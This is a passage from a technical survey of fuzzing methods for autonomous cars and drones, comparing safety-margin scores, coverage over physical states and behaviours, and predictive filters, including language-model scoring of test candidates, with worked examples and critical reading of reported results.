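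PGFuzz applies the same idea to drones. Kim and colleagues took 56 rules from manuals and source code comments (30 for ArduPilot, 21 for PX4 and five for Paparazzi) and translated them into temporal logic. The work took about 13 hours.

One of the ArduPilot rules is the parachute rule mentioned earlier, with its four conditions on motors, flight mode, climbing and altitude. A violation requires the parachute to be open and at least one condition to fail. PGFuzz therefore computes

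D = −min(p, max(a, m, v, h))

where p is 1 if the parachute is open and −1 if it is not. The values a and m are 1 if the motors are disarmed or the mode is forbidden, and −1 otherwise. The last change in altitude, as a share of the current altitude, gives v. The shortfall below the minimum altitude, as a share of that minimum, gives h. A negative D means that the drone has broken the rule.

Kim and colleagues give the example of a flight with a minimum altitude of 100 metres. The motors are armed and the mode is allowed throughout, so a and m stay at −1.

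| Step | Altitude in metres | Parachute | v | h | D | Next input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95 | closed | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 | open parachute |
| 3 | 95 | closed | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | more throttle |
| 4 | 99 | closed | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1 | wind speed 5 |
| 5 | 104 | closed | 0.05 | −0.04 | 1 | open parachute |
| 6 | 106 | open | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.02 | none |

ArduPilot rejects the first command to open the parachute because the drone is too low. It accepts the second while the drone is climbing, which breaks the rule.

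D stays at 1 until the violation occurs, so it guides the search no better than a crash would. As long as the parachute is closed, p is −1 and changes in the other values don't affect D. PGFuzz avoids this problem by also tracking the values separately. When an input raises one of them, PGFuzz stores the input and the value it was given, then reuses that value the next time it picks the same input. In this flight, more throttle raised v from 0 to 0.04, so PGFuzz stored "increase throttle". The stored values serve the same purpose as the saved "b" in the four-byte program.

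PGFuzz found that ArduPilot did not properly check three of the four parachute conditions. But the evidence for its distance measure is weaker than the total of 156 bugs suggests. All 90 software crashes counted as violations of a single rule, which requires the drone to keep sending a regular signal to the ground. A crashed program stops sending that signal, so a fuzzer can detect these crashes without temporal logic.

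### Where a score misleads the search

A fuzzer that always continues from the worst run can get stuck at a local optimum, where no small change makes the run worse, although a much worse scenario exists elsewhere. Suppose a slippery patch on one bend makes the car slide a little, and the same patch on the next bend would send it into a wall. Moving the patch a few metres in either direction reduces the sliding, so the fuzzer leaves it where it is. Kim and colleagues concede that DriveFuzz can get stuck in this way and miss bugs that have little to do with its score.

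The DriveFuzz paper also acknowledges that some failures may not affect the score at all. It gives the example of an attacker who paints a false curved lane on a straight road. If the car follows the paint smoothly onto the pavement with nobody nearby, it never brakes, accelerates or turns hard, so its score stays close to zero, the best possible value. The lane oracle would report the failure once it happened. But if the false lane led the car only halfway to the pavement, the scenario would score as excellent driving, and DriveFuzz would discard it.

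One remedy is to add terms to the score. Kim and colleagues suggest measuring how closely the car keeps to its original route, which would expose the painted lane. Testers can also change the weights to suit the failure they care about most. But each new term needs its own weight, and as the worked example showed, changing a weight can reverse the order of two drives. Extra terms also help only with dangers someone has anticipated.

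Restarting helps with local optima because the new search may begin nearer to the second bend. DriveFuzz restarts when it abandons a trip after too many cycles, and AV-Fuzzer also has a restart mechanism. Restarting doesn't help with the painted lane, because the score is equally uninformative from every starting point.

Like scores, written rules cover only what somebody wrote down. Kim and Kim gave RoboFuzz the 21 PX4 rules from PGFuzz, and it detected 26 of the 36 violations that PGFuzz had reported. The other ten required deliberate faults that RoboFuzz doesn't produce, such as switching off the satellite receiver. PGFuzz missed all of RoboFuzz's new bugs, partly because its rules left out some of the specifications that RoboFuzz checked. Some of the bugs also needed a precisely timed stream of commands, and PGFuzz controls only the order of its inputs.

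A fuzzer can also look for different ways to break each rule. A search that only minimises D may keep returning to the easiest violation of the parachute rule, such as opening the parachute during a climb, and never try the others. Sun's *LawBreaker* describes a fuzzer that tries to cover as many ways of breaking a specification as possible. With China's traffic laws as the specification, it found 14 violations by Apollo, and 173 of its test cases caused accidents. This approach applies the main strength of coverage guidance, its preference for something new, to the rules instead of the code.

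*VioHawk* (2024) raises a different objection to scores. A low score identifies a promising scenario but doesn't show which part of it to change, or how, so the fuzzer wastes many runs on unhelpful mutations. VioHawk translates traffic laws into areas on the map that are hazardous at a given moment. While a light is red, for example, the junction beyond it is hazardous. The fuzzer then chooses mutations that should draw the car into that area. This gives the search a definite target, but it works less well for laws that aren't tied to a particular place on the road, such as a duty to switch on the headlights in fog.

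## The case for measuring coverage over physical states

A fuzzer that always continues from the most dangerous run may find the same accident repeatedly. Coverage guidance avoids this on ordinary programs because it rewards anything new. Some researchers therefore want to keep coverage guidance for autonomous systems, but count the places, scenes or behaviours that tests have reached instead of the code. A fuzzer for a car or a drone would then favour runs that reach new ones.

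In *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2021) argue that code coverage may help find implementation bugs, but that driving safety depends on how the vehicle behaves.

### A score for the variety of failures

Sheikhi and colleagues make this idea precise in their fuzzer, CPSFuzz, which scores how varied a set of failures is. Variety matters because a hundred crashes at the same bend may all have one cause. Adding a failure must never lower the score, adding a duplicate must not raise it, and adding a failure similar to an earlier one must raise it less than adding a dissimilar one.

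Grouping nearby failures into clusters and counting the clusters breaks the first of these rules, because a new failure that falls between two clusters can join them and lower the count from two to one. When Sheikhi and colleagues tried this on crashes in a simulated car race, many crashes along one side of the track merged into a single cluster.

To use CPSFuzz, the tester first chooses a projection P, which reduces the vehicle's state at the moment of failure to a few numbers, and a range B for those numbers. In the race there was only one number, the percentage of the lap that the car had completed, from 0 to 100. CPSFuzz then draws a normal curve, a bell shape with an area of 1, centred on each failure. At every point it takes the height of the tallest curve, and the score is the area under the resulting outline:

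S = ∫ max N(P(y), σ²)(b) db, over all points b in B,

where the maximum is over all failures y, and σ sets the width of the curves. Because the score uses the tallest curve and not the sum, a second identical failure leaves the outline unchanged. A new curve can raise the outline but never lower it.

The paper's example has failures at 20 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. Their curves hardly overlap, so the score is 2.0. A third failure at 25 raises the score to 2.595 rather than 3, because its curve overlaps the one at 20.

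The size of that increase follows from the shape of the curves. Two curves a distance d apart cross halfway between their centres, and each is the taller one on its own side of the crossing. The area of a normal curve up to a point d/2 beyond its centre is Φ(d/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two curves together therefore give

area = 2Φ(d/2σ).

This equals 1 when the failures coincide and approaches 2 as they move apart. In the example, the failure at 60 contributes 1, which leaves 1.595 for the pair at 20 and 25. So Φ(5/2σ) is about 0.798, 5/2σ is about 0.83, and σ is about 3. At that width, a new failure adds 0.13 to the score if it is one unit away from its only close neighbour, 0.60 if it is five units away, and 0.90 if it is ten units away.

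σ determines how far apart two failures must be to count as different. It also limits the score, because the outline can't rise above the peak of a single curve, which is about 0.4/σ. On a scale of 0 to 100, the score is at most about 13 if σ is 3, or about 40 if σ is 1. Sheikhi and colleagues set σ to 1 for the race, where CPSFuzz scored 21, more than the other fuzzers they tried.

### Choosing which part of a run to change

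AFL uses coverage to decide which inputs to keep. CPSFuzz keeps any input that doesn't end in a failure and picks the seeds it has used least often. It uses coverage to decide which part of the chosen seed to mutate.

It first finds the region of the chosen space with the lowest score, where it has found the least variety of failures. It then finds the interval of the input sequence that corresponds to that region, and randomly inserts, removes or replaces commands only within that interval.

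Suppose every crash so far has happened in the first 40 per cent of the lap, and the stretch from 60 to 70 per cent has the lowest score. In the chosen seed, the car drives that stretch between the 30th and 35th seconds, so CPSFuzz changes only the commands for those five seconds. Because the race simulator is deterministic, the car reaches the 60 per cent mark in the same state as before. This avoids the problem in the drone example, where changing the first gust altered the drone's position for all the later ones. CPSFuzz uses successful runs as seeds because a run that crashed at 20 per cent has no commands for the later stretch.

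The scheme works well for a race because the car passes each part of the track once, in a fixed order. If the tester had chosen to cover speeds instead, the car might travel at 20 metres a second several times in a lap, or never, and the tester wouldn't know which commands to change. A nondeterministic simulator would also weaken the method, since the car might reach the chosen stretch in a different state.

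### Blocks of road and reachable surroundings

Hu and colleagues use a simpler measure in their fuzzer, ASF. They divide the driving area into one-metre squares, and ASF keeps a test if the car drives over a square that no earlier test reached. Most of its mutations shift the other vehicles slightly, mirror their positions across the centre of the area, move them at random or insert new ones. It can also change the traffic lights.

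ASF would keep the painted-lane drive that DriveFuzz discards, because the car crossed blocks where no car had driven before. A car that stays in its lane on a fixed route covers much the same blocks every time, so a new block often means that the car has swerved, overtaken or changed lanes.

Hu and colleagues compared three fuzzers by testing Apollo in a single driving scene, with 40 runs for each fuzzer. ASF found two collisions and one near-collision, AV-Fuzzer found one near-collision, and random testing found no collisions or near-collisions. In one of ASF's collisions, there were stationary vehicles ahead of the car and to its right. Apollo planned to borrow the left lane without checking what kind of line it would cross, drove onto a double yellow line and hit a traffic cone.

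The planning error is real, and Baidu fixed it in a later version. But the difference between three cases, one and none in 40 runs of one scene could easily be due to chance. Hu and colleagues speculate that AV-Fuzzer got stuck at its near-collision, a local optimum, while ASF moved on to new trajectories.

Blocks of road also don't account for a car's speed or what else is nearby, so a car that crosses a block at 10 kilometres an hour counts the same as one that crosses it at 60. The blocks have no height either, so a car on a bridge and a car underneath it are in the same block. Autoware failed to distinguish these two positions when it lost track of where it was under a bridge.

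*PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) measures coverage using both the vehicle's speed and its surroundings. It combines sensor readings with a calculation of where the vehicle could physically go from its current state, and leaves out objects outside that region because they matter less to the vehicle's behaviour. It then reduces what remains to a simplified geometric outline. A test adds to coverage if it produces outlines that earlier tests did not.

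For example, a car travelling at 30 metres a second could reach a van parked 80 metres ahead within three seconds, but a car at 5 metres a second would cover only 15 metres in that time. With a three-second horizon, the van would be part of the first car's situation but not the second's, although the road and the van are the same.

Hildebrandt and colleagues studied two vehicles on two simulators and found a high positive correlation between coverage over physical states and the number of crashes a set of tests exposed. In *Towards Reliable AI*, Neelofar and Aleti (2023) report a similarly strong correlation between their own measures and bugs found. They also plot a set of tests in two dimensions so testers can see which areas are still empty.

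These correlations support using physical-state coverage to judge a finished set of tests. They are weaker evidence for using it to guide a fuzzer. Larger sets of tests tend both to cover more and to find more failures, so a correlation can arise even if coverage itself does nothing to reveal failures. Guiding a test generator by a coverage metric can also reduce the number of defects it finds, as happened with neuron coverage.

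### Scenes as graphs

A scene graph represents a moment on the road. Each car, lane or traffic light is a node, and each connection between nodes is a relation, such as "in the left lane" or "within ten metres". Two scenes with the same graph count as the same situation, even if every car is a little further along the road in one of them.

Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gap between Sensor Inputs and Driving Properties*, present a tool that builds such graphs in the CARLA simulator. They used it to develop S3C, a measure of how well a set of camera images covers a written test specification. They report that S3C can also identify inputs more likely to cause failures.

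The tool builds its graph from the true position of every object, which it takes from the simulator. Building the graph from a camera image is harder. An older tool that does so assumes that every road has three lanes, and its perception errors produce wrong graphs, which a tester could mistake for new situations.

*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses both simulated scenes from CARLA and scenes recorded in real traffic. It compares scenes in two ways. The first method checks whether a scene contains any of a set of manually defined standard patterns. The second trains a neural network to place similar scenes close together. This avoids defining patterns by hand, but makes it harder to explain why two scenes count as similar.

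### New behaviour by the car itself

BehAVExplor (Cheng, Zhou and Xie, 2023) measures coverage over the car's behaviour rather than its surroundings. The fuzzer records attributes of the car's motion, such as speed and heading, ten times a second. For each one-second window, it calculates eight statistics per attribute, including the mean, minimum and variance. It then groups the windows into ten clusters of similar behaviour. Each drive becomes a sequence of cluster numbers, which might correspond to behaviours such as cruising, braking, turning and standing still.

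To compare two drives, BehAVExplor counts the positions at which their sequences differ, adds the difference in length, and divides by the longer length:

distance = (differing positions + difference in length) / longer length.

If one drive has 10 entries and another has 12, and they differ in three of the first ten positions, the distance is (3 + 2)/12, or about 0.42. A drive counts as new if its distance from every stored drive is more than 0.4, so the second drive would just qualify if only the first were stored. Counting the extra entries matters because a car stuck behind a slow vehicle may do the same things as a car on a clear road, only for longer.

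A fuzzer that rewards only variety would fill its queue with unusual but harmless drives. To avoid this, Cheng and colleagues' BehAVExplor also keeps a drive if it came closer to a violation than its parent did. It gives each seed an energy that determines how often the fuzzer picks it, and a seed gains energy when its mutants fail or get closer to failing.

An initial seed starts with an energy of 1. It loses 0.05 each time the fuzzer picks it, and another 0.05 for each harmless mutant until one of its mutants fails. If the mutants also come no closer to a violation, the energy falls to 0.5 after five of them. BehAVExplor then gives the other cars entirely new routes instead of making small changes to their positions and speeds. After ten such mutants, the energy reaches zero and the fuzzer stops picking the seed.

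Cheng and colleagues compared BehAVExplor with random testing, AV-Fuzzer and SAMOTA, a search method that uses a fast approximate model to help choose tests. They tested Apollo in four road situations, giving each method five 12-hour runs in each. A violation was a collision, touching a line the car may not cross, or failing to reach the destination. They sorted the violations by hand into distinct kinds. The table gives the average number of kinds per run in three of the situations.

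| Situation | Random | AV-Fuzzer | SAMOTA | BehAVExplor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going straight across a junction | 6.2 | 6.8 | 4.2 | 9.4 |
| Turning left at a junction | 4.8 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 8.0 |
| Following a lane | 4.4 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 5.6 |

In the lane-following tests, AV-Fuzzer found almost twice as many violations as random testing (29.8 against 15.6) but fewer kinds of them, which shows how a search for danger can become narrow. The two junction situations don't show this pattern.

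BehAVExplor's lead is consistent, and its 12-hour runs with five repeats are much better evidence than ASF's 40 drives. But in each of the three situations, more than half of its violations were failures to reach the destination, which are often less serious than collisions. BehAVExplor also changes the other cars' routes, whereas AV-Fuzzer and SAMOTA change only the points and speeds along a route, so part of its advantage over them may come from the wider range of inputs.

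### Requirements, parameters and types of conflict

Testers can also list what to cover before they start. Chip designers have long worked this way. Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015), in *Coverage-Driven Verification*, applied the method to a robot that hands an object to a person. They wrote five requirements and counted each as covered if a test triggered its check. One requirement was that the robot must release the object if the person is looking at it, holding it and close enough.

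None of 100 random tests triggered that check, because none produced all three conditions at the right moment. Four tests derived from a formal model of the handover triggered all five checks. But only the random tests revealed that the simulation could end before one of the checks was complete if the person activated the robot late.

In this case, code coverage exposed the same gap by showing that the random tests never ran the code that opens the gripper. The control program had only about 200 statements and a separate block for each stage of the task, so its code corresponded closely to the robot's behaviour. This supports the argument for code coverage on small components.

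The same paper mentions situation coverage, which counts combinations of external events. For example, a tester who lists four road layouts, three kinds of weather, five types of road user and six manoeuvres has 4 × 3 × 5 × 6 = 360 combinations. One simulator could run them all in 15 hours at 150 seconds each, which is manageable only because the list is short.

Parameter coverage concerns the settings inside the driving software, such as the thresholds and cost weights that a planner uses to choose a path. Its aim, according to *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), is to ensure that tests exercise the variables relevant to the car's decisions. Apollo's planner, for instance, keeps a margin of 0.4 metres from stationary objects. On an empty road, the car would drive the same way with a margin of 0.6 metres, so that drive does not test the margin. A tester could find this out by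 changing the setting and repeating the drive, but each check requires another simulation.

SCOUT uses a list of 68 types of traffic conflict from a large study of human drivers. One type is another vehicle turning across the car's path. Yildiz and colleagues, at Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro, started with 90,000 short scenes recorded by real autonomous vehicles. A mostly automatic tool designed by experts labelled 10,000 of them. The researchers used 8,000 of these to train a large model that processes images and text, which then labelled the remaining 80,000 scenes. They trained SCOUT, a much smaller model, to predict those labels from data the car's perception software has already computed.

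On 2,000 test scenes, SCOUT averaged an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the large model. F1 combines the share of predicted conflicts that are real with the share of real conflicts that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1. SCOUT took 7.3 seconds per scene, the large model 69.4 seconds, and a person 10 to 15 minutes.

Yildiz and colleagues suggest using SCOUT for simulation-based testing, but they measured coverage without connecting it to a fuzzer. SCOUT would be fast enough, since processing one scene per run would add about 5 per cent to a 150-second simulation, compared with 46 per cent for the large model. Its errors could be a bigger problem, because a fuzzer that saves runs with new conflicts would also save runs in which SCOUT had wrongly detected one.

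### How fine the distinctions should be

Every one of these measures has to define when two runs count as different, and a definition can be too coarse or too fine.

ASF's driving area is about 124 metres by 62. Ten-metre blocks would divide it into about 90, many of them off the road. A few drives would cover all the reachable blocks, after which no run would count as new and the fuzzer would have no guidance. One-centimetre blocks would number about 77 million, and even two nearly identical drives would cross different ones. The fuzzer would therefore keep every mutant, and its search would be close to random mutation, as it would be with no feedback. Hu and colleagues chose one-metre blocks for simplicity and left finding the best size to future work.

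Information theory gives a way to express this. If a share p of runs count as new, a yes-or-no signal carries at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per run. This is zero if no run is new or if every run is. It is 0.47 bits if one run in ten is new, and 0.08 bits if 99 in 100 are. AFL's one new queue entry in 10,500 runs gives roughly 0.0014 bits per run, which is enough only because AFL is so fast. A scenario fuzzer needs a measure that divides its runs much more evenly. Even then, the information is about novelty and may have little to do with failures.

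SCOUT's labels could likewise be counted coarsely or finely. A fuzzer that rewarded each of the 68 conflict types once would soon have few left to find. Rewarding each of the 2,278 pairs of types could guide a search for longer. But counting every combination of labels as a separate situation gives 2^68, or about 3 × 10^20, and a long, busy drive would almost always produce a new one. The scene-graph tool lets a tester adjust the level of detail by representing the road as a dense set of points, as lanes, or not at all, which affects whether a car moving forward a few metres changes the graph.

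Each added variable multiplies the number of cells, even if its values are divided coarsely, as the count of a drone's state combinations showed. CPSFuzz avoids this by projecting all the variables onto one dimension, but the tester then decides in advance which differences matter. If one car hits the barrier 30 per cent of the way round the lap and another hits its opponent at the same place, the two count as a single failure. Sheikhi and colleagues suggest examining the state at the moment of a crash to determine who was at fault or which side the opponent hit. Each detail would distinguish more failures, but it would also add a dimension to cover.

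*Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tu et al., 2023) presents GUARD, a framework that fits a statistical model over the whole range of the scenario's parameters and uses a probability threshold to divide that range into regions. GUARD doesn't use cells, so the tester doesn't have to choose a cell size, but still has to choose the parameters and the threshold.

Supporters of physical-state coverage can reply that code coverage is also imprecise and partly arbitrary, but still works. AFL groups execution counts into eight arbitrary ranges and does not record the order in which edges run, yet this rough measure of novelty is enough for its search to keep making progress. Sheikhi and colleagues also tried several values of σ and found that the scores changed but the ranking of the fuzzers did not.

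The comparison with AFL is fair, but AFL starts from distinctions that programmers built into the code, and a grid of road blocks isn't connected in this way to the car's decisions. The result for σ is reassuring only for a moderate range of values. If σ were tiny, the score would just count distinct failures, and random testing, which caused more crashes than CPSFuzz in the race, might well score higher.

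BehAVExplor answers the charge of arbitrariness better by letting the data define the categories. It recalculates its clusters whenever it finds new behaviour, so nobody has to decide beforehand what counts as braking or turning. The tester still sets the number of clusters, the one-second window and the threshold of 0.4, and still decides to describe only the car's own motion. Because of that last choice, the measure doesn't distinguish a car that brakes for a pedestrian from one that brakes in the same way for a plastic bag.

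BehAVExplor also keeps drives that come closer to a violation, so it can save some runs whose differences its clusters miss. It would still discard a run that was neither new nor closer to a violation, even if the software had nearly failed. For example, the navigation node crashed when a laser scan arrived just after the node had freed an old map. If the scan arrives just before the node frees the map, the robot drives normally, and its motion doesn't show how close the program came to crashing.

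## The case for predicting which tests are worth running

A fuzzer can calculate a safety margin or a coverage score only after the simulator has finished the run. Because simulation is so slow, supporters of a fourth approach want the fuzzer to generate far more candidate tests than it can run and use a predictive model to reject most of them before simulation.

Prediction can be used alongside the other approaches. The model may predict a collision, a distance to an obstacle or a broken rule, but the fuzzer still needs an oracle for the tests it runs.

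### Ranking scenarios with a neural network

AutoFuzz, the fuzzer from *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles*, adds such a model to an evolutionary search. The tester picks a traffic situation, such as a right turn behind a car that slows down, and AutoFuzz varies 11 to 47 settings within the limits of the simulator's grammar. When looking for collisions, it favours scenarios where the car came close to other objects within its camera's view or hit something at high speed. Like AV-Fuzzer, it uses a genetic algorithm to make the next generation of candidates.

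A small neural network then estimates how likely each candidate is to cause a new violation. AutoFuzz retrains this network in every generation on the results of all earlier runs, and keeps only the highest-ranked candidates. If the estimate for one of these is uncertain, AutoFuzz uses the network's gradients to adjust the settings and raise the estimate, then corrects any setting that breaks the grammar. It also drops candidates that closely resemble violations already found.

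In four traffic situations, with six runs of each method, AutoFuzz found 10 to 39 per cent more distinct violations than the best competing method. It found fewer violations without the gradient step, and fewer still when the network was also removed, so the predictions contributed. Some of the tested systems were easy to make fail, though. In 700 simulations of one camera-based controller, AutoFuzz found 575 distinct violations.

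One collision shows why prediction can be hard. The car hit a pedestrian when the vehicle ahead was moving at 3 metres a second, but not at 2 or 4. At 4, the car detected the pedestrian earlier, and at 2, it was going slowly enough to stop. The network would have to learn that the dangerous speed lies between two safe ones.

For their 2026 review, Song and colleagues presented AutoFuzz and 16 other research proposals to 21 practitioners at the car company. The practitioners found AutoFuzz promising but could not adopt it yet. Many of the company's scenarios come from recorded logs that engineers can't fully search or modify, and its infrastructure can't run arbitrary simulations at large scale. The practitioners also wanted a common framework for comparing such tools. These obstacles apply to most scenario fuzzers, so they provide little evidence about whether prediction works.

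### Short tests around near misses

Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, predict which moments of a drive are worth testing. Their tool, Foresee, looks for near misses in simulated drives that ended without a failure. It picks out vehicles that came within 10 metres of the car and pedestrians who came within 50 metres, then checks which of them crossed the car's path. For the others, it recalculates the car's trajectory with small errors in speed and rate of turn, and marks a road user as critical if any of these trajectories passes within two metres of them.

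Foresee ranks the risky moments and cuts a six- or ten-second clip around each of the top few. It then makes four variants of each clip by changing the nearest road user, for example by swapping a car for a different model or altering its steering.

Using up to four ten-second clips per drive, Foresee found about 94 collisions in 6.4 hours on the driving system InterFuser. An exhaustive search, which centred a clip on almost every second of every drive, found about 233 in 66.5 hours, so Foresee found 40 per cent as many collisions in about a tenth of the time. Clips cut at random points found only 33, so the forecasts helped. On a second system, Transfuser, the advantage over random clips was much smaller, with 28 collisions against 21.

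Naziri and Stocco also ran two rounds of DriveFuzz and gave Foresee the drives in which DriveFuzz had found no failures. DriveFuzz found 33 failures in InterFuser and 37 in Transfuser, and Foresee found another 31 and 17, respectively. This is good evidence that the tools complement each other, but it doesn't show which is better, because Foresee received only the drives left over from DriveFuzz.

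About 90 of Foresee's 122 collisions in the ten-second clips were side-on with other vehicles. One of Foresee's mutations gives the nearest vehicle a random steering angle, so some of those vehicles may have swerved into the car under test when it had no chance to avoid them. The clips also start from artificial states, because the driving software probably begins each one without the memory it had built up during the original drive.

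### Scores from a language model

AutoFuzz's network started with the results of 500 simulations. A large language model has already learned from a lot of text, so it might make useful predictions from the first test. Zhu and colleagues' tool, SAFLITE, gives such a model a safety rule in plain English, the drone's current state and a list of mutants. In one example, the rule is to stay at least 1.5 metres from obstacles, the state is the drone's position, and each mutant specifies the sizes and positions of two obstacles. The model explains what each mutant would probably do and scores it from 0 to 10. The fuzzer then runs the highest-scoring mutants.

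Zhu and colleagues first asked three models to distinguish normal flight logs from problematic ones. GPT-3.5 was right 68.6 per cent of the time, Mistral-7B 62.9 per cent and Llama-2-7B 47.1 per cent, which is no better than guessing. The paper describes 117 logs, but no whole number of correct answers out of 117 gives 68.6 per cent, whereas 24 out of 35 does. If there were only 35 logs, the margin of error for GPT-3.5 would be about 15 percentage points. Judging completed flights is also a different task from predicting what a new test will do.

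The next experiment used specific rules. For each of eight bug cases from PGFuzz's list, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the broken rule and the drone's state when the bug occurred, and had it score every input that PGFuzz might have chosen. In six cases, the input that triggered the bug scored above 7, which put it in the top group. In the other two, that input received a middling score because GPT-3.5 had the names of the inputs but not their values.

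It is unclear how much this helps. The abstract gives 93.1 per cent as SAFLITE's average increase in the chance of choosing a bug-triggering input, but the text gives that figure for a single rule and 94.7 per cent as the average. Neither figure fits the rest of the data. For the single rule, GPT-3.5 put 4.9 per cent of the inputs in its top group. If the bug-triggering input is in that group, choosing at random from the group makes finding it about 20 times as likely, whereas a 93.1 per cent increase would less than double the chance.

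In a live test, PGFuzz with SAFLITE found the PX4 Hold-mode failure after 126 rounds, compared with 269 for PGFuzz alone. Each figure comes from a single search. If every round has the same small chance of success, two runs of the same fuzzer would differ by at least this ratio about 64 per cent of the time.

The best evidence comes from three tools built for a drone-testing competition. Each tool places obstacles along a drone's route, and a test counts if the drone hits an obstacle or comes within 1.5 metres of one. The table gives totals over six missions.

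| Tool | Successful tests alone | With SAFLITE and GPT-3.5 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHyperion-UAV | 29 | 97 | 234.5% |
| CAMBA | 33 | 44 | 33.3% |
| TUMB | 73 | 86 | 17.8% |

Zhu and colleagues think the gains for CAMBA and TUMB were smaller because these tools change each test only slightly, so the model gives the candidates similar scores.

DeepHyperion-UAV improved with every model, even Llama-2-7B, which doubled its total to 58. This is odd because Llama-2-7B did no better than chance on the flight logs. Judging an obstacle's position may be easier than reading a log, but part of the gain could be luck or a side effect of how the researchers connected the tools. A control that chose among the same mutants at random would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

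### Newer language models

These three models are far weaker than current ones. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mission (Im)Possible*, used GPT-5.4 to look for flaws in ArduPilot and PX4. Their system collects the code that each drone command affects across all modules. GPT-5.4 then reads this code, proposes a specific flaw and writes a simulator test for it. For example, if the operator changes the home altitude during a PX4 flight, the drone keeps flying towards the old target height but checks its arrival against the new one, so it may circle a waypoint indefinitely.

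GPT-5.4 proposed 428 flaws. The system dropped 235 that the simulator could not confirm, such as those involving grippers or cameras, and tested the other 193. Two experts confirmed that 107 of these, more than half, were real flaws, or 105 after merging duplicates. However, 57 of the 105 were mistakes in handling a command's inputs, such as accepting a negative radius for a geofence. Such mistakes are easier to spot in code than an instability caused by the drone's physics. The experiment also can't show how many flaws GPT-5.4 missed.

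The results depended heavily on what the models were given. GPT-5.4 found the altitude flaw in all three trials when it received only the relevant code, and in none when it received the full source files. A second model judged 50 flight logs with an F1 score of 0.81 and 3 false alarms when it had a specific flaw to look for, compared with 0.67 and 11 false alarms when it did not. This difference supports Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that a vague definition of a problematic flight held their models back.

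In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Gu, Koufos and colleagues (2026) use a language model, GLM-5-Turbo, to write driving scenarios with fog, rain or darkness, but not to choose among them. A separate program selects which earlier scenarios to develop further, using simple scores for how often and how badly they failed and how new the result was.

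On a simulated highway, adding this program and a shared record of results raised failures from 14 to 52 per 100 scenarios. On a roundabout, failures fell from 58 to 52 per 100. Each setting had 50 iterations, so the fall amounts to about three scenarios and could easily be chance, but the rise on the highway is hard to explain by chance. The simulator was simple and the car followed fixed rules, so the result may not carry over to real driving software.

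### When a filter saves time

Whether a filter is worthwhile depends on a few quantities. Let f be the share of candidates that would fail if the fuzzer ran them, r the time for one run and p the time for one prediction. The filter keeps a share k of the failing candidates and a share h of the harmless ones. Without a filter, each failure takes r/f to find on average. With one, it takes

(p + r(fk + (1 − f)h)) / (fk).

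This is less than r/f if

p < r(1 − f)(k − h).

Suppose 2 per cent of candidates fail, a run takes 150 seconds and a prediction takes 2 seconds. Suppose also that the filter keeps 80 per cent of the failing candidates and 20 per cent of the harmless ones.

| For 1,000 candidates | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction time | none | 33 minutes |
| Runs | 1,000 | 212 |
| Simulation time | 41.7 hours | 8.8 hours |
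| Failures found | 20 | 16 |
| Total time per failure | 2.1 hours | 35 minutes |

The filter would save time in this example as long as each prediction took less than 150 × 0.98 × 0.6 = 88 seconds. For a parser that runs 1,000 times a second, the limit would be about 0.6 milliseconds, far too short for a language model to answer. Prediction therefore suits autonomous systems because their tests run slowly, which is also why ordinary fuzzing doesn't suit them. AutoFuzz takes about 10 seconds to prepare each generation of 50 runs, or 0.2 seconds per run, while each simulation takes about 40 seconds.

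When simulations are slow, the accuracy of the predictions matters much more than their speed. If the filter keeps the same share of failing and harmless candidates, k − h is zero and even instant predictions save no time. Naziri and Stocco tried to predict which near misses would turn into collisions from the time to collision, the distance and the relative speed. Their classifier caught 64 to 86 per cent of the dangerous cases in four of five scenarios, but only 31 per cent in the fifth. Between 59 and 88 per cent of its warnings were false. Such a filter could still save time, but would miss many failures.

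Even a perfect filter yields at most one failure per run, so filtering can speed up the search for failures by a factor of at most 1/f, where f is the fraction of scenarios that fail without it. In Gu and colleagues' roundabout tests, f was 58 per cent, so the limit was about 1.7. In their highway tests, f was 14 per cent, so the limit was about 7.

The formula also leaves out the computation needed for training. Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, trained a small network on 2,716 simulations of one drone mission with randomly generated obstacles. They then used it to choose tests for three other missions by rotating and shifting the obstacles to match the first. Of the 900 tests they simulated, 375 (42 per cent) brought the drone within 1.5 metres of an obstacle, compared with about 10 per cent of the random tests.

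If the researchers had spent the training runs on random tests of the new missions, with the same hit rate, they would have found about 265 such tests. The filter needs N runs to catch up, where

0.417N = 0.098(N + 2,716),

so N is about 830. The 900 runs were therefore just enough to repay the training. Any further mission would benefit without new training runs, provided that the predictions remained accurate.

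### Failures the predictor has not seen

The calculation counts all failures equally, but a predictor that learns from known failures may reject unfamiliar ones. Suppose 18 of the 20 failing candidates in the example resemble earlier failures and two do not. If the filter keeps 16 of the familiar ones and rejects both unfamiliar ones, k is still 80 per cent and the time per failure is still 35 minutes. But the fuzzer will never find the unfamiliar kind, which unfiltered testing would find about once every 21 hours.

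AutoFuzz's network learns only from scenarios that AutoFuzz has run, so retraining may not correct its mistakes. If the network wrongly gives a whole group of scenarios low scores, the fuzzer doesn't run them, and the training data won't include the results that would correct those scores.

Predictions can quickly get worse in unfamiliar conditions. In Shrinah and colleagues' experiments, the typical error was 0.5 metres on new tests of the training mission, but 0.7 to 1.5 metres on the other three missions. An error of 1.5 metres is as large as the distance that defines a dangerous test, so the filter may discard many tests that would have brought the drone too close. The researchers attribute the larger errors to the shape of the routes. On two of the missions, other parts of the route passed through the same area, and the network had no data on how the drone would meet the obstacles there.

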